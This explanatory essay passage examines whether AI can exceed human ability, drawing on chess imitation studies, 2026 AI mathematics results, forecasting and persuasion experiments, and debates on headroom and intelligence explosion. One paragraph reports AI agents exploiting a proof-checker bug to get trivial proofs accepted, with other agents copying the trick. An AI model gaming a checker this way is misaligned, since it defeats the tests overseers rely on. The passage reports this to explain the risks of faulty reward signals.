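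Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a related argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. To predict text well, he said, a model has to learn about the thoughts and feelings behind it. He argued that a model that had learned what makes some people more insightful than others could predict what a person wiser than anyone alive would say. Sutskever thought this would work "to a pretty decent degree", though not indefinitely. But no such person has written anything for the model to learn from, so pretraining can't correct these predictions. The model might produce good advice, or only text that sounds wise.

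### How pooling removes errors

A model also learns from millions of people at once, and a group can be more accurate than any of its members. Suppose *n* judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. If *n* is odd, the majority is right with probability

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where *k* runs over every number of correct judges greater than *n*/2, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of *n*. With three judges who are each right 70% of the time, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. A majority of 11 such judges is right about 92% of the time.

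The gain depends on the judges making independent errors. If they all learned from the same faulty textbook and make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, however many judges there are. If they share a misconception that makes them all wrong on 20% of questions but make independent errors on the rest, the majority can't be right more than 80% of the time. Pooling lowers accuracy when most judges are usually wrong. If three independent judges are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35% of the time.

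### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model that learns only by imitation can benefit in this way. They trained small language models on games from the chess website Lichess, using only players up to a certain rating. The training data gave the moves and result of each game, but not the rules or the board positions. The researchers then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to several weaker levels.

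The models that learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1500 scores about 95% against one rated 1000, though this is only a rough guide because Lichess uses a slightly different rating system. The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

The result also depended on how the models chose their moves. A language model gives each possible move a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely one. At a temperature of 1, it plays moves in proportion to their probabilities, while near 0 it almost always plays the most likely move.

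Suppose three players face a position with one good move, and they find it 60%, 50% and 40% of the time. Their mistakes are scattered over many other moves. A model that imitates the group perfectly at a temperature of 1 plays the good move 50% of the time, which is worse than the best player. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their idealised setting, such a model can never beat the best player, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. Lowering the temperature towards 0 works like taking a majority vote, so the model plays the good move almost every time because it is the most common choice.

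A model that learns from people can also combine their different kinds of expertise. If a heart specialist, a kidney specialist and a skin specialist each guess at random outside their own field, the correct answer to a heart question still gets the most votes, because the wrong guesses are spread out. By picking the answer with the most votes, the model can do better overall than any of the three.

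Most of the gain in chess came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, a temperature near 0 raised the chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably well until they make one blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because the players it learned from were too similar. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, players in the set that went up to 1500 chose a narrower range of moves. They write that a player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random errors. Voting would not remove the weaknesses that 1500 players share.

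The experiment shows that an imitator can outperform everyone it learns from. But none of the models reached expert strength, and Zhang and colleagues state that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. Although pooling can remove errors that people make separately, it can't supply knowledge they all lack.

### Learning from results instead of people

AlphaZero got past this limit by not using human games at all. It started with only the rules and a neural network that knew nothing about good play, and improved in a loop:

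1. The network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning.
2. A search looks ahead from these suggestions and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
3. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search chose and the final result.
5. The improved network guides the next search, which finds still better moves.

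The search finds better moves than the network would choose on its own, and the rules determine which side won. No step depends on what people know about strategy, so human knowledge doesn't limit how well the program can play.

Developers use reinforcement learning in a similar way to train language models on problems with answers that a computer can check. This only works if the model sometimes succeeds. If it has one chance in a thousand of solving a problem, a thousand attempts give it a 63% chance of at least one success to learn from. Pretraining on human text makes the model good enough to succeed sometimes, but human ability no longer determines how capable it is by the end of training.

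Training a model on its own output can fail if nothing checks that output. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models trained repeatedly on unfiltered output stop improving and can even get worse. They think self-generated data could still be useful if extra computation, such as search, made the answers better than the model's usual ones. In fields where only an expert or a long experiment can identify the better answer, human judgment becomes the limit again.

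A faulty checker also causes problems. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents soon used the same trick, though some objected and tried to alert the organisers. Training that rewarded every accepted proof would have improved the agents' ability to exploit the bug rather than their mathematics.

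### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is a good test of whether learning from people limits AI to what people can do, because it has unsolved problems and a reliable way to check proofs. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

Early claims of success were misleading. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had actually found published solutions that the owner of a website about these problems had missed. Finding them was useful, but GPT-5 had not solved the problems itself.

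By May 2026, OpenAI had announced that a new model had solved the planar unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). The problem asks how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, given a set number of points on a flat surface.

To find out how common such results are, Epoch AI asked Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website, to choose the most interesting and difficult of its 652 open problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the resulting test of 68 problems. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a leading journal. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean.

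Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and four other models solved none. Epoch also gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more.

| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
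| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The successful attempts were cheap, but most attempts failed, so Epoch spent over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. The test understates what Astra can do, because Astra had to find each argument and then translate it into Lean. For the unit distance problem, the written proof was 18 pages and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mostly because the Lean version had to include a proof of an advanced result that was missing from Lean's library.

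These solutions were not in the models' training data, since nobody knew of any when Epoch created the test in August 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems between them by 29 October, many through a single release by OpenAI. AI had therefore solved problems that no person was known to have solved. It is unclear whether people could have solved them, because few mathematicians work on any one of these problems at a time, and nobody gave a team of experts the same problems and budget for comparison.

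### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. OpenAI claims a full solution in 63% of the groups and solutions to special cases in another 27%, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this much computing costs between $100 and $1,000.

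The model tried about 4,000 problems, and International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has called on OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

Mathematicians have not confirmed most of the results. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported at the end of November that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly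 serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the proofs Lean has not checked.

A Lean proof is strong but not conclusive evidence, because Lean checks only the statement someone has given it. When Leech and colleagues wrote in October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems. In an earlier case, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about how fluids flow, along with a Lean proof. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

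Mathematicians' reactions to the manuscripts also illustrate the limits of human judgment as a training signal. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Another mathematician could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. If developers had rewarded only proofs that experts found convincing at first sight, training might have discouraged some correct ones. Lean accepts any proof whose steps are all valid, however badly written, but it doesn't measure whether people can learn from the proof.

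### New concepts or new combinations?

The most striking result in the release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. These zeros are complex numbers with a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, is that the real part is always 1/2. Before this release, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a sliver at each edge of the range, and the sliver narrowed as the imaginary part grew. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which by symmetry also rules out real parts below 1/8.

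This result has a Lean proof, and its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the function, so it is unlikely to differ from the claimed result. Leech and colleagues describe the result as unprecedented if true, but rate the originality of its methods much lower. The paper introduces a new sieve, a technique for counting numbers, but presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. By that account, the model combined known ideas to prove something that experts had thought would require proving the whole Riemann hypothesis.

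In another case, the model seems to have avoided an obstacle that had stopped everyone else. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers by adding and multiplying, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The same question for solutions in fractions had remained open because nobody could find a suitable way to define the whole numbers in terms of fractions. The model's proof doesn't need such a definition, but it depends on two other results from the release that mathematicians had not confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

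A later claim has drawn more criticism. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind particle physics. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit looked through the 1,147-page manuscript and wrote in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that he saw few of the new ideas the subject needs. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he also argued that the model had proved a weaker kind of existence than the official prize problem requires. Woit is a strong critic of the announcement, and outside assessments of some of the material were still incomplete.

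So far, most of what experts have been able to assess looks like new combinations of known methods. This is strong evidence, at least in mathematics, against the claim that AI can't go beyond what people have already done. It is weaker evidence against Lerchner's hypothesis, which allows for recombination. But recombination is hard to distinguish from creating new concepts, because human mathematicians also build new ideas out of old ones. The problems are a poor test of new concepts, since people stated them in existing terms. It would be better evidence if mathematicians adopted a definition from one of these proofs and used it on other problems, but that takes time.

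The model may also have generated some of the problems itself. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked about this. This would matter if true, because choosing a good question is closer to forming a new concept than answering someone else's question is.

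Some of the model's results also go against expert opinion. On 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which sets a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Experts had long assumed that the hypothesis was true, so a model that only pooled their views would have agreed. A valid proof can correct an error that everyone shares, so if the disproof survives scrutiny, it would be a clear case of a model getting past the beliefs of the people it learned from.

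Scientists have to test a new concept in physics or biology by experiment, because a program can't confirm it just by checking each step of an argument. Success in mathematics is therefore much weaker evidence that AI trained on human text will soon make discoveries of this kind in the other sciences.

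## How much better than humans can a task be done?

AI can do much better than people at a task only if the task has enough headroom, which is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Noughts and crosses has no headroom because people can already play it perfectly, so even the most intelligent machine could do no better than draw against a careful adult.

Draughts can be played somewhat better than humans play it. A program that plays perfectly never loses, and it wins whenever its opponent makes a losing mistake, as almost everyone eventually does. But a person who made no such mistakes would draw every game against the program, and a more intelligent opponent could do no better.

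Open-ended work, such as writing novels or designing engines, has no known maximum. We learn that there was headroom only when a person or machine does better than anyone before. This was also true of chess, where the top program of 2020 was rated 676 points above the human record. Chess therefore had at least that much headroom, and nobody knows how much more remains before perfect play.

Grace discussed headroom in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), her response to the argument that advanced AI would probably destroy humanity. She expects little headroom in three kinds of task:

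- People already come close to the best possible result. Machines can't solve a Rubik's cube much more reliably than people who know how.
- People already get most of the value. If forks are 95% as good as they can be, a machine might improve them faster than human designers do, but it can't make them twice as good.
- Doing better quickly becomes intractable, as in predicting the weather far ahead.

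Grace expects more headroom where people compete with one another, where faster work is worth more and thinking takes up most of the time, or where people use clumsy methods. People can hold only a few digits in their heads, so it was perhaps predictable that machines would far surpass them at arithmetic. She suspects that she applies intuitions developed for water to economics. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, but considers the question open.

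The amount of headroom also depends on how we measure success and how narrowly we define the task. Solving a Rubik's cube leaves almost no room for greater reliability but plenty for greater speed. By the nineteenth century, candle makers may have had little left to improve, but even a perfect candle lights a room much worse than a light bulb does. A lack of headroom in today's tasks is therefore weak evidence that AI couldn't achieve the same ends much better in another way.

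### How chance limits forecasting

Some tasks have little headroom because the outcome depends on chance. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster says *f*, the expected score is

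*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

On the right-hand side, *p*(1 − *p*) is the irreducible error, which no forecaster can avoid, and (*f* − *p*)² is the penalty for giving the wrong probability. For an event with a true probability of 70%, the expected scores are:

| Forecast | Irreducible error | Penalty | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
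| 60% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the best possible expected Brier score is 0.21 (lower is better), and a forecaster who says 60% is already within 0.01 of it. No amount of intelligence could lower the expected score to 0.10, because the event has a 30% chance of not happening whatever anyone predicts.

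However, what counts as irreducible depends on the available evidence. Suppose public information gives each of 100 governments a 70% chance of re-election. Someone with better polling might discover that half have a 95% chance and the other half 45%. The average is still 70%, but the best expected score falls from 0.21 to about 0.15. An AI that found evidence people had missed, or made better use of evidence they already had, could therefore beat the apparent limit. It couldn't do this for an event that was random in itself, like the decay of a particular atom.

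### The case that people are already near the limit

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that few real tasks leave much room above trained people with good tools. They make the case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University:

1. What matters about AI is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and people get most of their power from technology. Modern people differ little from their distant ancestors biologically, but can do far more.
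2. AI should therefore be compared with people who use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help.
3. Speed is an important human limitation, and it explains why machines dominate chess. But most work doesn't require fast calculation or fast reactions. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can automate the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole.
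4. In many other areas, most of the remaining error is irreducible, and people are already close to the limit.

The second step makes the conclusion too easy to reach. People can always copy an AI's answer, so people with AI should do about as well as the AI alone, however much better it is than they are. In chess, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the program. The pair matches the program only because the person contributes nothing. Genewein and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing superintelligence with experts who had only the technology of 2010.

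Grace makes a more modest version of the point about tools. An AI that produced art by itself in late 2022 would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps only slightly faster than an artist in 2022 with an image generator. She thinks AI agents would keep an advantage in quick tasks, because using a tool takes effort, but that the advantage might be small in large, important tasks. One reader replied that if AI is better than a person, two AI systems working together should beat a person working with one AI system.

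Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that are easier to test. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. The second is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They acknowledged that AI might gain a small advantage from minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting and limited patience in persuasion.

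Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep increasing, and neither prediction implies otherwise. They later wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the core of their thesis is its account of how AI and society affect each other, rather than any specific impact. A failed prediction would leave much of their view intact, but it would be strong evidence against the claim that people are close to the limit.

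### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of persuasion so far, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people recruited online. In the first three of their four experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

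The table shows how much each group of human persuaders changed people's agreement, compared with the control group, and how much more AI changed it than they did. Both figures are in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change they produced | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
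| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for an average of eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The lead over coached debaters comes from a separate analysis, which puts the lead over uncoached debaters at 6.0 points. The highest of 318 estimates for individual persuaders was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI.

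AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from how much it could write. Debaters typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues made AI write at about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of people and AI systems, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did. The experiment is therefore evidence that there is room to do better than humans at changing people's minds, but not necessarily at informing them.

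This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed rarely matters outside tasks like chess. Writing speed appears to have decided the outcome of a political discussion, which most people wouldn't describe as a test of speed. But the experiment didn't test people with good tools. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A canvasser with prepared answers might have closed much of the gap, and one who pasted in an AI's answers could presumably have closed all of it.

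The effects also faded. In September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations, the researchers surveyed participants again. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. AI was still ahead by 1.5 points.

### Does giving to charity count as acting against one's interest?

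In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or, in the control group, to an AI about an unrelated subject. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, when participants received another £1 to keep or give away, neither effect was detectable.

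Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected this kind of evidence. When an earlier study asked people to give up a £20 bonus, they objected that people often donate to charity voluntarily. The objection is reasonable. Donating is against people's interest in the narrow sense that it leaves them poorer, but someone who gives 50 pence to help children may be glad of it the next day, unlike someone who gives their savings to a swindler. The amounts were also so small that few people had much reason to resist.

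The donations therefore don't refute the prediction about self-interest, but they do weaken the argument behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor named persuasion as an area where human performance is close to the limit, yet AI had more than three times the effect of professionals at a task they do for a living. Human persuaders may be far from the limit when the request is harmless and close to it when the request would hurt the listener, but nobody has shown this. A direct test would be hard to run ethically, since researchers would have to persuade people to do things they would regret.

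### AI against the best forecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark takes some of its questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. Nobody knows the answers when the AI makes its forecasts, so they can't be in its training data.

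*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reported a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The difference is larger than it looks. If the superforecasters had given the true probability every time, an extra 0.02 would mean that the model was typically wrong by about 14 percentage points, the square root of 0.02. The institute projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

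In July 2026 the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A statistical test found no significant difference between an entry from the company Cassi AI and the superforecasters (*p* = 0.41). The institute said the results suggested parity rather than a lead for AI, and warned that they might change as more questions were resolved.

Critics have attacked the human baseline from both sides. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in a single round in 2024, while AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound, because a statistical adjustment has to connect forecasts made on different questions two years apart. On the other side, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's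 2025 results pointed out that the human score is the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of its members, so comparing it with a single AI system is unfair to the AI. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would fix only the first problem.

Other claims of parity come from backtests, in which an AI "predicts" events that have already happened. In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, one method scored 71.0 on a scale where higher is better, against 70.9 for the superforecaster median. Backtests are weaker evidence because the answer may leak into the AI's searches, for instance through a misdated web page. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, concluded that no claim of parity had yet been tested rigorously enough to rule out leakage or statistical noise.

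Some evidence also suggests that all forecasters are close to a limit, at least on questions from prediction markets, where ForecastBench gives them the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 human and AI forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than if they had copied the price. None reliably beat the price after allowing for the number of comparisons, though the Cassi system and the superforecaster median came close. The price may already include nearly everything anyone could know, but a small improvement would also be very hard to detect with so few resolved questions.

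Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting, especially people working in teams with tools. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a blog post, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. This is premature for forecasting, because AI has at best matched superforecasters.

But equal scores don't show that people are near the limit either. If AI is improving steadily, it will match people at some point before it passes them. Later scores will be much better evidence. In 2025 the institute found that models' Brier scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, a model that matched the superforecasters at 0.081 would reach about 0.065 a year later. If scores stay near 0.08 for several years while AI improves at other tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor will look right. The superforecasters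 seem to expect AI to go further. In a survey published in February 2026, their median prediction was that AI would beat them on ForecastBench by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

### When a small lead is worth a lot

Even where there is little headroom, a small lead can be decisive in competition. In the earlier example of an event with a true probability of 70%, a forecaster who says 60% has an expected Brier score only 0.01 worse than someone who knows the true probability. If the forecaster sells tickets for 60 pence that pay £1 when the event happens, the better-informed person can buy them and expect to make 10 pence on each, a return of 17%, at the forecaster's expense. After 100 independent bets of this kind, the buyer has about a 98% chance of being ahead.

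Similarly, an AI only slightly better than people at predicting share prices could make a fortune, and one slightly better at persuasion could decide a close election. Swaying an election would be harder than the experiments suggest, because a campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its AI for a quarter of an hour. So whether AI can far surpass people at a task is a different question from whether it can beat them.

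Grace points out that competition can also cancel the gains. If prosecutors and defence lawyers both have similarly brilliant AI, verdicts may come out much as before. An AI could then be far better than any human lawyer without making trials much fairer. If only one side has the better AI, that side keeps the advantage.

### Do surroundings limit what intelligence can achieve?

Chollet made a broader argument in a November 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. An intelligence explosion is a process in which each AI designs a better one until AI far surpasses people. Chollet argued that a better brain alone would achieve little, because "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence."

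Chollet gave several examples. Children who grow up in the wild without human company never acquire language. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had no books and few intellectual challenges. Today's most intelligent people do not take over the world or solve every major problem, though we might expect them to if brains were what mattered. He concluded that an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in the modern world, would probably achieve no more than a clever person does. But he thought civilisation as a whole might eventually build machines more intelligent than any individual.

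Grace's essay supports part of this. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean because other people have built up the necessary knowledge, tools and institutions. Even within one society, high intelligence doesn't seem to bring overwhelming power. By the estimates Grace cites, people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people with an average IQ. She also notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the famously brilliant John von Neumann among them.

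Yudkowsky replied to Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.) His main objections were these:

- Human brains are so alike, as he had argued in 2008, that the limits of the cleverest people tell us little about the limits of intelligence. Someone could have argued in the same way that no human would ever walk on the Moon, because the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets.
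- No person could invent the strategy of Go alone and then beat the best players, who learn from centuries of earlier games. AlphaGo Zero did it in three days of playing against itself.
- Children may need human company because it was always there, so evolution had no reason to produce a brain that could develop without it. That doesn't show that such a brain is impossible.
- Any mind needs some experience to learn a task, but it doesn't follow that it needs a lot. An AI might take three days to learn to control an octopus's body, which would hardly hold it back.

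Yudkowsky also asked what would happen if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but had to use ordinary computers. He guessed that progress might be 50 times as fast. That is much more than Chollet's argument would lead us to expect, but it also implies that surroundings matter, since 95% of the extra speed would be lost.

Chollet's examples are good evidence that surroundings explain most of the difference between a Stone Age genius and a modern office worker, but much weaker evidence about how two very different minds would compare in the same surroundings. An AI that has read most of what people have written starts with much of what the Stone Age genius lacked. OpenAI's model learned from much the same published work that mathematicians can read, yet it solved problems that no person was known to have solved, so in mathematics, at least, surroundings were not what had held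 people back.

The Go example has its own weakness, because a Go program needs nothing from its surroundings except the rules, while curing a disease requires patients, laboratories and permission to run trials. Grace adds that people's power depends on rights and relationships, such as the right to own property or hold office, which societies may refuse to give to AI. Chollet's argument is therefore more convincing as a claim about how much an intelligent system can achieve in the world than as a claim about how well it can think.

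### Limits that apply to any intelligence

Some limits would remain even if an AI had ideal surroundings. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds:

- Physics. No signal travels faster than light. Erasing information uses a minimum amount of energy, and there are limits to how fast a computer can run and how much information a given space can hold.
- Real time. Where a simulation can't replace an experiment, the result takes as long as the experiment does.
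- Physical manipulation. Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter are impossible.
- Observation. Measurements are never perfectly precise and knowledge is never complete, which limits both prediction and control.
- Computational complexity. Some problems probably need so many steps that no practical computer could solve every case.
- Logic. Some true mathematical statements have no proof within a given system of rules, and no program can solve the halting problem.

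These limits apply to people as well as machines, but most are far above human ability. The fastest human nerve signals travel at roughly 100 metres per second, about three million times slower than light, so a machine could be much faster than a brain and still be far below the physical limit. The limits of logic give people no advantage over machines, since nobody has a general method for deciding whether a program will ever stop.

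Limits on computation often matter less in practice than they seem to. Programs can find the shortest round trip through 60 towns, even though there are about 7 × 10⁷⁹ possible trips, far too many for any computer to check one by one. They do this by ruling out huge numbers of routes at once. Genewein and colleagues note that complexity limits often concern the worst case, and that approximate solutions can be very good.

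Limits on observation are the most likely to be close to what people can already do. Suppose small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measurements a thousand times more precise would then extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because a thousand is roughly ten doublings. But people get near this limit only with satellites and supercomputers, and someone who predicts the weather by looking at the sky is far below it.

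The gap between human performance and the best possible performance has to be estimated separately for each task. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if we count large groups of AI systems working together. They expect diminishing returns, or limits on computing power, to determine where it stops. They also warn that we can't tell from the fundamental limits whether a superintelligence could achieve particular things, such as curing ageing or restoring the climate to its pre-industrial state.

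## Would a human-level AI gain an advantage from speed and copying?

Besides slow neurons and a narrow birth canal, the brain's energy needs and the way evolution works are reasons to doubt that human ability is a natural maximum. An adult brain uses about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of the energy the body needs at rest, so our ancestors would have needed more food to support a larger one. Evolution also keeps only changes that help straight away, so it can't redesign an organ from scratch. In the human eye, for example, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit. The octopus's eye, which evolved separately, has its fibres behind those cells and no blind spot.

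Most of the biological limits on the brain don't apply to AI hardware. A large data centre uses over a million times as much power as a brain, and its size isn't limited by the need to fit through a birth canal. In *Superintelligence*, a review of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) concluded that physics allows arrangements of matter and energy far more intelligent than the human brain.

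That makes minds smarter than ours possible, but it doesn't show how hard they are to build. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thought AI research might one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity that human intelligence also faces. Such a wall could explain why whales and elephants, whose brains are larger than ours, are not superintelligent. If brains stopped improving because food was scarce, engineers can get further by paying for more electricity, but that won't help much if the cause was Bengio's wall. We can't tell which it was from brains alone, because all of them have depended on food.

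### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom imagined a simulated brain that ran 10,000 times faster than a biological one. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any mind or organisation that exists today.
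- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer, much as people are cleverer than chimpanzees.

Developers with a human-level AI could try to run it faster or run more copies by buying more computers, but they would need a better system to improve the quality of its thinking. Speed can't always make up for lower quality. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would ever reach a human insight. It probably wouldn't, but a person with a thousand years to think about a problem might well make progress on it.

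### What can a program do that a brain can't?

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds, all of which increase with computing power.

| Advantage | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading and writing far faster than a person |
| Processing speed | Finishing a line of thought sooner, or following many at once |
| Memory | Keeping much more in mind, and memorising much more |
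| Independence from any one machine | Moving to a better computer, possibly in the middle of a task |
| Exact copying | Starting many copies of a trained system, including everything it remembers |
| Shared learning | Passing on one copy's experience to all the others |

Exact copying is the hardest advantage for people to match. Training a surgeon takes more than a decade, and training a second takes just as long. Once developers have trained an AI, each further copy costs only the computer that runs it. They can also pause copies when there is no work. Bostrom adds that they can edit a copy and see whether it improves, an experiment that would be unethical to run on a person.

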